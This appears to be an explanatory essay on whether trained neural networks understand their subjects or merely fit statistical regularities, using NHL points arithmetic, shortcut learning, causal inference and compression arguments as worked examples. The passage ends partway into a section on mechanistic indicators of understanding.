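# Do trained neural networks understand their subjects or only fit statistical regularities?

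## What it would mean for a network to understand hockey

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a chess position, into an output, such as the next word or a move, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its makers run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, instead of writing rules about language or chess into it. Networks built this way translate between languages, beat the best human chess players and answer questions about ice hockey.

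Researchers disagree about whether such a network can understand its subject. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, allows that AlphaFold 2, a network that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, might understand how proteins fold. Others attribute such successes to shallow pattern matching. Millière and a colleague (2026), in a survey of the dispute over language models, trace it to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are.

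Hockey is a convenient subject for this question because some of it is very simple and some of it is not. A team's points in the National Hockey League (NHL) standings can be calculated with one line of arithmetic. How a lone defender should play two attackers, or why supporters mind losing to one rival more than to another, can't be worked out that way. A network could get the arithmetic right and still be wrong about defending and rivalries.

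### How a network learns

The numbers that training adjusts are the network's parameters, or weights. A network that computes hockey points can be tiny. Its input is a team's record: wins (W), losses in regulation time (L), and losses in overtime or a shootout (O). Its output is

aW + bL + cO + d,

and the four numbers a, b, c and d are its parameters.

Larger networks arrange many such sums in layers. Freeborn (2026) describes the standard design in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple non-linear function, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the non-linear function, all the layers together would reduce to a single weighted sum. The numbers the layers produce for a given input are the network's activations. They change with every input,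 while the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. For the points network, the loss can be the square of the difference between the output and the true total. The Boston Bruins of 2022-23 won 65 games, lost 12 in regulation and lost 5 in overtime, for 135 points, according to the NHL's list of Presidents' Trophy winners. If all four parameters start at zero, the output for that record is 0 and the loss is 135 squared, or 18,225. Calculus then gives the direction to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss, and how steeply the loss falls. Here it falls most steeply for a, which multiplies the largest number in the record. The procedure adjusts all four parameters slightly, moves on to other records, and repeats the step until the loss stops falling. This method is called gradient descent, and the largest networks learn by more elaborate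 versions of it.

A language model takes a stretch of text as input and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually followed. If "the Bruins finished the season with 135" is followed by "points", a model that gave "points" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that word, and a model that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes networks with billions to trillions of parameters that are trained this way on large parts of the web and on collections of books. Developers then usually train the model further, on particular tasks or to respond as users want. The first stage doesn't target hockey specifically, but a model that is good at predicting the number before "points" must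 have learned something about the standings, and the dispute is over what it has learned.

Low loss on the training examples proves little by itself, since a network might have stored them. Researchers therefore keep some data out of training and use it as a test. A network that does well on the training data but badly on the test data has memorised its examples, and often it has overfitted, meaning that its parameters reflect accidental features of those examples. A network generalises when it answers correctly on cases outside the training data.

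A network's size does not show whether it has memorised its training data or learned patterns that generalise. Freeborn describes a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which networks with millions of parameters perfectly fitted randomly assigned labels, which they could do only by memorising them. The same kind of network generalised well when the labels were real. A single network can also do both. Researchers have extracted passages of training text word for word from language models, but Freeborn judges such recall to be a very rare part of the models' output.

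Test data usually come from the same source as the training data. A network that passed every ordinary test may therefore fail when new cases differ in kind from the training data, a change called a distribution shift.

### One points table and three ways to get it right

Under the NHL's points rule, a win earns two points, a loss in overtime or a shootout earns one, and a loss in regulation earns none. ESPN's *What are NHL overtime rules?* describes a rare exception in which a team that pulls its goalie in overtime and concedes an empty-net goal forfeits its point. Apart from that exception, a record with W wins and O overtime or shootout losses is worth 2W + O points.

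Suppose every season has 82 games. One way to get every final total right is to store the total for each possible record in a table. W can be anything from 0 to 82, each value of W allows 83 − W values of L, and O makes up the difference. That gives 83 + 82 + ... + 1 = 3,486 possible records, so the table needs 3,486 entries. The rule gives the same totals using two numbers, the 2 and the 1.

Gradient descent can find the rule. If training ends with a = 2, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 0, the loss is zero on every record, and the parameters are the NHL's points system. Someone who inspected this network would see only fitted numbers. Every neural network consists of numbers adjusted to fit data, but this doesn't determine whether the numbers amount to the rule or to a list of cases.

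They might also amount to a different rule. In a full season W + L + O = 82, so O = 82 − W − L, and therefore

2W + O = 2W + 82 − W − L = 82 + W − L.

A network with a = 1, b = −1, c = 0 and d = 82 also gets all 3,486 records right. No test made up of full seasons, however large, can distinguish it from the network that holds the points rule. A test needs records from partway through a season or from seasons of a different length. Hockey-Reference's *NHL Scores* (2026) listed the Buffalo Sabres at 46-22-8 with 100 points on 3 April 2026, and ten days later the site listed them at 50-23-8 with 108. The league's trophy list includes shortened and longer seasons from earlier years.

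| Record (W-L-O) | Games | Points earned (2W + O) | Table of 82-game records | 82 + W − L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2022-23: 65-12-5 | 82 | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| A team early in a season: 6-3-1 | 10 | 13 | no entry | 85 |
| Buffalo, 3 April 2026: 46-22-8 | 76 | 100 | no entry | 106 |
| Buffalo, 13 April 2026: 50-23-8 | 81 | 108 | no entry | 109 |
| Colorado, 2020-21: 39-13-4 | 56 | 82 | no entry | 108 |
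| New York Rangers, 1993-94: 52-24-8 | 84 | 112 | no entry | 110 |

(In 1993-94 the third figure counted ties, which were also worth one point.)

The formula's output exceeds the true total by 82 minus the number of games played. It is far too high in October, nearly right in early April and exact on the last day of an 82-game season. The NHL (2026) expanded the 2026-27 schedule to 84 games per team, so the formula's final totals for that season will be two points too low for every team. The stored table would need 3,655 new entries to cover the season, but the points rule works unchanged.

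The formula is closer to correct than its October answers suggest. In effect it gives each team one point for every game on the schedule, adds a point for each win and subtracts one for each loss. With the number of games actually played in place of 82, it would agree with the points rule in a season of any length. Its only error is using a constant where it needs a variable, and data from full seasons contain nothing that would correct this. The formula is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that gives right answers in a limited range of cases. It rests on a statistical regularity, a pattern that holds in the training data whether or not it reflects how the subject works.

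Which perfect fit does training reach? There are infinitely many to choose from, since

2W + O + k(W + L + O − 82)

gives the right total for every full season whatever the value of k. The points rule has k = 0 and the full-season formula has k = −1. When gradient descent starts with all four parameters at zero and runs to the end, it settles on the perfect fit whose parameters have the smallest sum of squares. If the inputs are the plain counts of wins and losses, that works out at k = −0.0004 or so, and the network gives the 6-3-1 team 13.03 points, which is as good as correct. If an engineer first divides the three counts by 82, a routine kind of rescaling, the same procedure on the same seasons ends at k = −0.75 and gives that team 67 points. Nothing about hockey decides between the two outcomes.

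If we plot each record as a point with coordinates W, L and O, all the full seasons lie on one flat triangle. A full season that was missing from the training data still lies on the triangle, among records that were present, and every formula in the family gives the right answer for it. A mid-season record lies off the triangle, where the formulas give different answers. Freeborn reports a similar picture for realistic data. Images and sentences have so many dimensions that, in one sense, almost any new case falls outside the region enclosed by the training examples. They also seem to cluster on much thinner surfaces, and networks probably do poorly on cases off those surfaces.

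Researchers have found something close to the full-season formula in a real language model. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which the model has to pick which of two statements fits a given argument. Google's BERT came close to human performance. Other researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to roughly that of random guessing. Researchers call this kind of reliance on superficial cues shortcut learning. The original score correctly measured how often BERT was right on that test but did not show that it was relying on these words.

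### What the question asks

Suppose that one network holds the stored table, another the full-season formula and a third the points rule. People could know all the facts about these networks and still disagree about which of them understands the points system. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) argue in *Machine understanding* that much of the wider debate consists of disagreements like this one. Any claim about machine understanding has the form "S understands T", and they propose making the debate more exact by specifying both the system S and the target T.

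The system said to understand hockey could be language models as a class, one trained model with its parameters frozen, that model with access to outside resources such as the web, or the model and the person prompting it together. The choice matters because a model that can fetch the current standings may report correct point totals without having the points rule in its parameters. What the system is said to understand also varies. It could be the points rule, the offside rule, the tactics of a power play, last night's results, or what a player feels after an overtime loss. Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others.

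Most of the disagreement is about the relation between S and T. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of actual observations and gives the right distance in 83% of the cases on a test. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula ignores air friction, so EQUATION is right in only 76% of the same cases.

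Two scientists accept all these facts. Dr Benchmark holds that performance is at least part of understanding, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply than EQUATION does. Dr Decode regards performance as indirect evidence and cares about what the system contains. EQUATION contains something about the process that generates the data, whereas LOOK-UP's table leaves that process implicit at best. A larger test of the same kind would not settle their disagreement, which is about whether a good score is part of understanding or only evidence of it.

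Chen and colleagues distinguish two basic accounts of understanding, and two further requirements that one can add to either.

On a model-based account, understanding depends on internal structure. The usual candidate is an internal model, or world model, which mirrors the parts and relations of the network's subject and which the network uses. This account favours EQUATION over LOOK-UP, and the points rule over the stored table. The full-season formula is as compact as the points rule but has the wrong structure, because in it an overtime loss adds nothing and a regulation loss takes a point away. So the network needs more than a short formula; the formula has to correspond to how the points arise. Chen and colleagues see two difficulties with this account. First, nobody has settled which internal properties count, or how to establish reliably that a network has them. Second, a structure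 the network does not use should not count, since few people would credit someone with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if their brain encoded it but they kept misapplying it.

On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. LOOK-UP need not qualify, because most people who judge systems by performance care about generalisation, and if the test includes a time missing from the table, LOOK-UP has no answer while EQUATION has a good one. Some philosophers put particular weight on questions about what would have happened if things had been different, such as how a hockey team's points would change if its record were different. Removing one regulation loss, as if the game had never been played, should leave the team's points unchanged, but the full-season formula adds one. If that loss becomes an overtime loss instead, the formula correctly adds one, because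 the number of games has not changed. A tester who asked only the second kind of question would find no fault with the formula. The persistent difficulty for ability-based accounts is therefore how to infer a general ability from a finite set of results. This is one reason to look inside networks, either by using small separate models to read facts off the activations or by deliberately changing the activations.

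The first additional requirement concerns causal history. Suppose a second hockey league uses the same points system as the NHL, and a network trained only on that league's results ends up with the parameters 2 and 1. Its internal workings and answers would match those of a network trained on NHL seasons. Someone who thinks that understanding depends on the right causal connection to its target could still deny that this network understands anything about the NHL. Chen and colleagues make the same point with an AI therapist that knows a patient called Alex but has never met another Alex, who happens to be just like the first. On this view, LOOK-UP is not obviously the weaker system, because its entries may come from real measurements, although its understanding would be narrow.

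The other requirement is subjective experience, which is relevant to John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions. Experience seems irrelevant to understanding a rule about standings, but more relevant to understanding what it is like to lose in overtime. Chen and colleagues remark that subjective experience offers no ready way to tell EQUATION from LOOK-UP.

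They leave the choice among these accounts open, accepting that there may be several kinds of understanding, that each can come in degrees, and that the accounts can be combined. They ask anyone who claims or denies that a system understands something to say which account the claim relies on and whether the evidence is the kind that account requires. In the hockey example, this advice already removes some disputes. The table of records above makes it unnecessary to argue over whether the full-season formula "really" understands the points system. It shows that the formula gives correct totals for 82-game seasons and wrong ones elsewhere, because it includes a fixed feature of the old schedule as part of the rule. No such table exists for a large language model, so researchers have to investigate both what the model contains and how far its abilities extend.

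### Where researchers have stood

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Mitchell and Krakauer report that 51% of 480 people agreed and 49% disagreed. Although 480 people completed the survey, Michael and colleagues base their reported results on the 327 who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5% of all those who qualified.

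A newer survey suggests that researchers' views have shifted somewhat. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports complete responses from 303 researchers in several fields, collected between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 36% marked language understanding as something that current systems lack, which Højer and colleagues interpret as a change since 2022. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the earlier question was about what a model could do in principle and the later one was about what existing systems lacked. Leaving a box unmarked also did not amount to saying that the systems had that quality. Nearly half of the respondents left embodiment unmarked, although a chatbot has no body. About 71% denied that current systems were intelligent, so many who did not mark understanding as lacking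 still denied that the systems were intelligent.

Neither survey asked people what they meant by understanding, and the four main positions differ on this. Sceptics hold that networks get answers right only by fitting statistical regularities in their data, without any grasp of the subject. A second camp holds that learning to predict accurately can give a network an internal model of its subject and, with it, some real understanding. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes a 2023 passage in which the computer scientist Andrew Ng expressed this view. A third camp holds that no structure or performance is enough without contact with the things the words are about, or without conscious experience. A fourth holds that understanding is an ability that comes in degrees, and that a network understands hockey to the extent that it can deal correctly with the questions and changed circumstances that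 hockey presents.

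## The case that networks only fit statistical regularities

Language models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, as Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Few sceptics claim that a model is a giant table of stored replies, like the imaginary conversation machine philosophers call Blockhead. The stronger sceptical position accepts that models produce new text, but holds that a network blends patterns from its examples, does well where examples are plentiful, and fails elsewhere because it never learned whatever makes the patterns hold. Such a network could write fluently about power plays without containing anything that corresponds to a game of hockey.

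The linguist Noam Chomsky made an early version of the case in 1957, against the statistical models of the time. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense but grammatical, while the same words in reverse order are ungrammatical. A model trained on text containing neither could rate them equally remote from English. Chomsky concluded that being grammatical differs from being frequent, and for decades many linguists held that nobody could learn the rules of a language from data alone. Millière and Buckner think modern networks have undermined that claim. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained models only on text in which each verb stood next to its subject, and the models still matched verbs to subjects when many words came between them. A separate argument about how children learn still stands, because language models are trained on far more words than any child hears.

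The best-known recent statement of this case is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). They argue that speakers mean to convey something and keep track of what their listeners know and believe. Readers of a stranger's text likewise build a partial picture of its author, so readily that they find intentions behind words that nobody meant. A language model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener, so they argue that its text can't rest on an intention to communicate, a model of the reader's mind, or any model of the world. Bender and colleagues call such a system a stochastic parrot, "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine. Bender has kept to this view, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classes language models among "synthetic media generating machines".

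Part of this argument is about intentions and contact with the world, a point Bender has also made with a thought experiment about an octopus. The part about statistics is the claim that the network contains no model of the world, which rests on an inference from how a system was trained to what it can contain. Millière and Buckner warn against this kind of inference, which they call the redescription fallacy: because developers trained a model to predict the next piece of text, predicting text is all it does. The inference ignores the further training that most models receive, and it treats the training objective as a complete description of the result. The points network was trained only to reduce its squared error, and it could still end up with the NHL's points rule.

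This reply removes a bad reason for denying that networks have models of the world, but it doesn't give a reason to think they do. Millière and Buckner accept that training data constrain what a network can learn, as training on full seasons constrained the points network. A sceptic therefore needs to show what text or trained networks lack. Sceptics have tried to do this with three more specific arguments.

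### Flat pieces joined together

The non-linear function in most standard networks, max(0, z), is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Its graph is two straight lines meeting at a kink. Adding such units together gives a function with more kinks, but it remains straight between them. For example, three units are enough to imitate squaring for small numbers:

f(x) = max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 2).

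This function gives the right answers at 0, 1, 2 and 3. At 1.5 it gives 2.5, close to the true square of 2.25. At 10 it gives 44 instead of 100, because the function continues in a straight line after its last kink. A larger network could put thousands of kinks between 0 and 3 and match the true curve there as closely as needed, but its output would still become a straight line somewhere beyond the data.

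With more inputs, the straight segments become flat pieces. Freeborn explains that a ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions with flat sides, and that within region k it computes A_k x + b_k, a weighted sum plus a constant. Freeborn trained a network with two hidden layers of 24 units on 262,144 points from a smooth landscape with a peak and a crater, and the network reproduced the landscape as many small flat facets. Freeborn concedes that neural networks, taken literally, are sophisticated curve fitters. The sceptic adds that a fitted curve is reliable only near the data points used to fit it.

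According to Freeborn, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tested this by training a small network on the function f(x) = x, which returns its input, using only even numbers. The network handled other even numbers nearby but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. This makes sense if the network received each number in binary, with one input for each digit, but would be puzzling if it received each number as a single quantity, since 5 lies between 4 and 6. In binary, every even number ends in 0 (4 is 100 and 6 is 110), whereas 5 is 101. Gradient descent adjusts a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights attached to a digit that is always 0 never change. The training data also fit the rules "always write 0 at the end" and "copy the last digit" equally well.

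Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, calls what Marcus's network needed to do "hyperpolation", which means estimating a function outside the whole subspace in which the data lie, rather than between the data points or further along in the same directions. A network trained only on full seasons needs to do the same to handle mid-season records.

The usual reply is that networks do more than interpolate. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the standard geometric definition, in which a new case counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, meaning that it equals some weighted average of training examples. With one measurement per case, the new value only has to fall between the smallest and largest old ones, but the condition becomes very hard to satisfy as the number of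 measurements grows. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, the number of examples needed is around 2^(d/2)/d, by a known theorem. That is roughly 11 trillion when d is 100, and d is 150,528 for a photograph in the ImageNet collection.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested whether a trained network's activations bring new cases back inside the hull. They used an image network that produces 512 activations per picture and picked some of these at random. With 10 activations, at least 90% of the test pictures in each of three collections lay inside the hull of the training pictures. With 30, only 14%, 0% and 1% did. Such networks still classify new pictures well, so a picture's position outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will classify it correctly.

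This result defeats the simple form of the argument, but not a better form. Averaging the pixels of two handwritten digits usually gives a smudge that is not a digit, but one digit can be changed gradually into the other through images that all look like digits. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, by the AI researcher François Chollet, describes the valid images as a thin curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. A network learns an approximation of this surface and places new cases between old ones along it. In this sense, a network can interpolate even when every new case is outside the convex hull. Chollet calls this local generalisation and contrasts it with the extreme generalisation people achieve through abstraction and reasoning. On this account, we should never expect a deep learning model to do "anything more than crude interpolation between its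 training samples".

That last sentence now looks too strong. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) discusses recent AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics, and crude interpolation is a poor description of a new proof, unless the term covers any recombination of known steps. Interpolating along the right surface is also an achievement. Averaging two photographs of a hockey power play produces a faint double image of the skaters. To produce a plausible position in between, a network would have to move the players, which would require having learned something about players and where they stand.

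The flat pieces are weaker evidence than they seem, because the points rule is a single flat piece and is right for every record. Language models mostly use a design called the transformer, which also multiplies activations by one another, so the flat-piece description doesn't fit them exactly. The remaining claim is that networks fail on cases that differ from the training data in a direction along which those data never varied.

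### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, argues for another limit. Data about which things occur together cannot by themselves answer questions about what would happen if someone changed something, or about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. In Pearl's notation, P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among cases where X is observed, and P(Y | do(X)) is its probability if someone makes X happen.

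For example, a hockey team that is losing near the end of a game often replaces its goaltender with an extra attacker. Suppose we record 500 games in which one team trails by a goal with two minutes left.

| Team with two minutes left | Teams | Lost | Share that lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing, pulled the goalie | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| Trailing, kept the goalie | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Leading, kept the goalie | 500 | 70 | 14% |

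Teams that pulled the goalie lost 85% of the time, and teams that kept him lost 27% of the time. A network could correctly use an empty net to predict defeat, but this wouldn't show that pulling the goalie causes defeat, since coaches do it when their teams are already losing.

Among trailing teams alone, pulling the goalie now appears to help, but two explanations would produce exactly this table. In one, pulling the goalie lowers any trailing team's chance of losing from 90% to 85%. In the other, it has no effect, and the coaches who do it happen to have stronger teams. If the 100 cautious coaches had all pulled their goalies, we would expect 85 losses under the first explanation and 90 under the second. A network that fits the table perfectly has no basis for choosing between them, and a million more games of the same kind wouldn't help. Recording each team's strength would separate these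 two explanations, but others would remain, involving factors nobody recorded. To decide which comparison to trust, we need either an assumption about causes or an experiment, such as having coaches decide by coin toss.

The mathematics is sound, but as an argument about language models it is weakened by the assumption that their data contain only passive observations. Text also records experiments and interventions, including medical trials, bug fixes that worked or didn't, and coaches' accounts of what changed when they altered a power play. If a league ran the coin-toss experiment and published the result, a network could learn that result by predicting the words of the report. The network would still be learning a pattern in text, but that pattern would carry information about P(Y | do(X)).

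The reply doesn't settle how much this information covers. People have written about only some of the possible changes, and much of what they write about causes is wrong. For a change that no text describes, a network would have to combine what it has learned about other changes in a way that matches how the subject works. Pearl's argument doesn't rule out learning this ability from text, but the existence of written experiments doesn't show that networks have learned it.

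Learning by acting does not guarantee a grasp of causes either. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a network that learned the video game Breakout by moving a paddle and seeing what followed, so every move was an intervention. The network became very good at the game, but its performance plummeted when researchers shifted the paddle's vertical position by a few pixels. Mitchell infers that it had learned only about arrangements of pixels in the original version, not about a paddle, a ball or bricks.

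### Rulers, overlapping words and expected goals

Breakout is one of several cases of shortcut learning in Mitchell's post. In another, researchers trained a network to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like those in its training data, but the researchers noticed that it was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when the picture contained a ruler, because malignant lesions in their data more often had rulers beside them. A language model tested in 2019 seemed able to judge whether one sentence followed from another, but it relied on superficial features such as the number of words they shared. Its score dropped sharply on sentences where those features didn't help, much as BERT's did when researchers removed the helpful "not".

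Sceptics conclude from these cases that we should expect networks to rely on many superficial cues, including some that nobody has noticed yet. Training reinforces whatever reduces the loss, and a cue that correlates with the right answer does so. Such a cue is often easier to learn than the property it correlates with. Test data from the same source contain the same cue, so a network that relies on it still scores well.

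A commercial model used in women's ice hockey badly overestimated the number of goals in one team's games. Expected-goals models like this one give each shot a probability of going in, and the probabilities add up to the number of goals the games should have produced. *Trained on what?*, a case study of the Canadian university team, reports that the model predicted 179.4 goals, 42% more than the 126 actually scored, excluding empty-net goals. The researchers built their own model from more than 14,000 shots in the same league, and it predicted 112.43 goals, 11% too few.

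The likely reason is that the commercial model came from a different kind of hockey. In *A comparison of shot selection and goal scoring*, Csiernik, Cavell and colleagues (2025) found that NHL players scored on 11.81% of their shots from the high slot, a central area some way out from the net. The figure was 5.71% in the Ontario women's university league and 5.47% in the Professional Women's Hockey League. A model that applied the NHL rate to 1,000 such shots in the university league would predict about 118 goals, when about 57 would be normal. The commercial model is proprietary, so its users can't check whether this happened.

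The case is good evidence that a regularity from one population can fail in another. It is weaker evidence about understanding, because the replacement model fixed the problem with no deeper grasp of hockey than a commercial model would have. The replacement, which Ben Csiernik describes in *The Non-Technical Explanation*, was an elastic net, a simple statistical method that fits weights to the recorded features of each shot while keeping those weights small. It had data from the right league, along with details such as screens and dangerous passes before the shot. If the model doesn't transfer well to American college hockey, Csiernik suggests adding a variable for the league. An experienced NHL scout might also overrate shots from the high slot on a first visit to a university game. The tendency for shots from the areas closest to the net to go in most often did hold across all three leagues.

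Defenders of networks can say something similar about rulers and overlapping words. The shortcut and the real subject were equally good guides in the training data, and nothing in it showed which one the network's makers wanted it to learn. With more varied data, such as benign lesions photographed with rulers, the shortcut would lead to errors during training. A low score can also mislead, by hiding an ability the network has. Millière and Buckner describe tests in which transformers almost completely failed to handle sentence structures that were missing from their training data. Later researchers traced much of the failure to accidental features of how the test's answers were written, and the networks did significantly better once these were removed.

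These replies don't remove the worry for large language models. Varied training data eliminate only the shortcuts that they contradict, and when the training set includes much of the web, nobody can list the shortcuts that remain.

### What the sceptical position predicts

Mitchell's view is less absolute than the stochastic-parrot label suggests. In the post, Mitchell allows that language models may have something like maps of places and may keep track of who is doing what in a story, but finds little evidence of detailed causal simulations. By August 2026, Quanta Magazine was reporting Mitchell's argument that AI is a kind of "alien intelligence" that works in non-human ways, and that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. This makes both successes and failures harder to interpret.

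The version of this position worth testing is that the patterns a network fits do not match the structure of the subject. Some other versions can't be tested. If "fitting statistical regularities" means only that training adjusted the parameters to fit data, it is true of every trained network. If a sceptic calls any structure found inside a network more pattern matching, no discovery could count against the claim.

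That version predicts that researchers should find many narrow heuristics inside networks, each tied to particular words or arrangements, as they have in some language models that do arithmetic. A probe might still read the score of a hockey game off the activations, because the score correlates with many features of a match report, but the network should make little use of it as a score. If researchers changed the activations so that the probe read 3-2 instead of 2-3, the network's statements about who was winning, who should pull the goalie and who would get the points shouldn't all change to match.

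The view that networks only fit statistical regularities also predicts that they will do worse when a problem's surface changes but its structure doesn't, as happened when the paddle was moved, and that they will give the old answer when the structure changes but the surface stays familiar. For instance, a researcher could tell a language model that a league gives three points for a win in regulation, two for a win in overtime and one for an overtime loss, then ask it to work out the standings from a list of results. A model that had learned only the patterns in NHL reports should tend to give two points for every win, as the NHL does, and should do so more often as the league's other rules moved further from anything people have written about.

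## The case that accurate prediction builds an internal model

Training that rewards only prediction could still produce an internal model, if that is the best way to predict. A hockey report might open by saying a team has 98 points, describe that night's game in 800 words, and end with "which leaves them with". The next word is 100 if the team won, 99 if it lost in overtime and 98 if it lost in regulation. A network that reliably predicts the right number seems to need some record of who won, whether the game went to overtime, and how many points the result was worth.

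Geoffrey Hinton, who helped introduce the standard method for training layered networks, contrasts today's language models with old autocomplete programs in a podcast interview, Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*. The old programs counted which words had followed each pair of words. When the input is a question, the next word is the first word of the answer, and Hinton thinks a network can't predict that word without understanding the question. The abstract of his 2025 lecture, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, describes a tiny language model from 1985 that learned features for words and how those features should interact. The model stored no sentences but could complete ones it had never seen. Hinton regards today's large models as its descendants.

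Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". (A token is a word or piece of a word.) He reasoned that people's thoughts, feelings and ideas produce the statistics of text, so a network that compresses those statistics has to capture something about what produces them. Andrew Ng was more guarded in *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023). He accepted that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding, but concluded that language models have complex enough models of the world that "to some extent, they do understand the world". His main evidence was a network trained on moves from the board game Othello. He also noted that models trained to follow instructions in English can follow them in other languages.

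This argument depends on the network predicting well enough, but nobody has said how well it must predict. An advocate could therefore blame any failure on predictions that were not yet accurate enough. Sutskever later described such failures in a second interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that a fifteen-year-old who has seen a tiny fraction of their data knows less but knows it more deeply.

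### Prediction as compression

Sutskever's remark about compression has an exact version, called the minimum description length principle. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the best hypothesis H for some data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to describe the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number it takes to describe the data with the hypothesis's help. If L(D) is the length of the data written out in full, the hypothesis compresses the data when

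L(H) + L(D|H) < L(D).

Suppose we want to send the points totals for all 3,486 possible records in an 82-game season to someone who already has the wins and losses. Each total lies between 0 and 164, which takes 8 bits, so the full list takes 27,888 bits. We could instead send a weighted sum, which has four parameters, allowing 8 bits for each and a generous 200 bits to explain how to use them.

| What we send | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits for the data, given the hypothesis | Total |
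|---|---|---|---|
| The full list | 0 | 27,888 | 27,888 |
| "Two points per win", with a correction for each record | 232 | 24,402 | 24,634 |
| The points rule, 2W + O | 232 | 0 | 232 |
| The full-season formula, 82 + W − L | 232 | 0 | 232 |

The second row still needs 7 bits per record for the points from overtime losses. Storing the whole list inside the hypothesis would save nothing, because it would only move the 27,888 bits from one column to the other.

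A large saving is strong evidence of a pattern because few lists have short descriptions. If the totals were random 8-bit numbers, then in any code whose messages need no separators, at most one list in 1,024 could have a description ten bits shorter than the list itself. For the saving of 27,656 bits here, the limit is one in 2^27,656.

With a language model, L(D|H) is the usual prediction loss, measured in bits. A word the model gave a probability of 0.5 takes 1 bit to encode, and a word it gave 0.01 takes 6.6. Lowering the loss therefore shortens the encoded text. But ordinary training doesn't count L(H), as *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out. Engineers often add a penalty for large weights, but even a small weight can carry a lot of information in its later digits. So a network can reduce its training loss by memorising, without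 compressing anything overall.

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains how to measure the full length of a compressed message without describing any parameters. A sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, start with identical untrained networks. Alice sends a first batch of answers and both train on it. She then uses the trained network to encode the next batch, they train again, and so on. At the end Bob has all the answers and an identical trained network, although Alice never sent a parameter. Memorising earlier batches doesn't shorten the encoding of later ones unless the answers recur, so the message gets shorter only if the network generalises.

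Yang and colleagues measure how many more bits Alice sends than she would have needed with the finished network. On two standard collections of small photographs, this excess correlated with the gap between training and test performance at 0.9 or higher. They note that researchers still disagree about whether simplicity explains why very large networks generalise.

Hinton describes an experiment in the Sana interview that fits the compression argument. He trained a network on handwritten digits after giving half of them permanently wrong labels, and its error rate still fell to 5% or less. The digits' shapes had a pattern that the network could learn, but the wrong labels presumably had none. This outcome isn't guaranteed, since the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2017 memorised random labels perfectly. Hinton also gives an example from language. When asked why a compost heap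 is like an atom bomb, GPT-4 answered that both involve a chain reaction: a hotter heap generates heat faster, and more neutrons produce neutrons faster. Hinton believes models find such shared structures because encoding two things with one structure takes less room.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that compression and understanding are closely linked but not the same. They hold that to understand a subject is to have a mental model of how its parts are related. Understanding brings compression because such a model can predict many facts, which then don't need to be stored separately. But compression doesn't require understanding. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of planetary records into three laws, but a stenographer could also have shortened the records by copying them in shorthand. Replacing "Boston Bruins" with "BOS" throughout fifty years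 of match reports would save a lot of space but reveal nothing about hockey. The full-season formula is a less obvious case because it compresses the list as well as the points rule does but has the wrong structure.

### Concepts, states of the world and principles

If compression isn't enough, researchers can look inside the network for other signs of understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of understanding and connects each to something they can look for.

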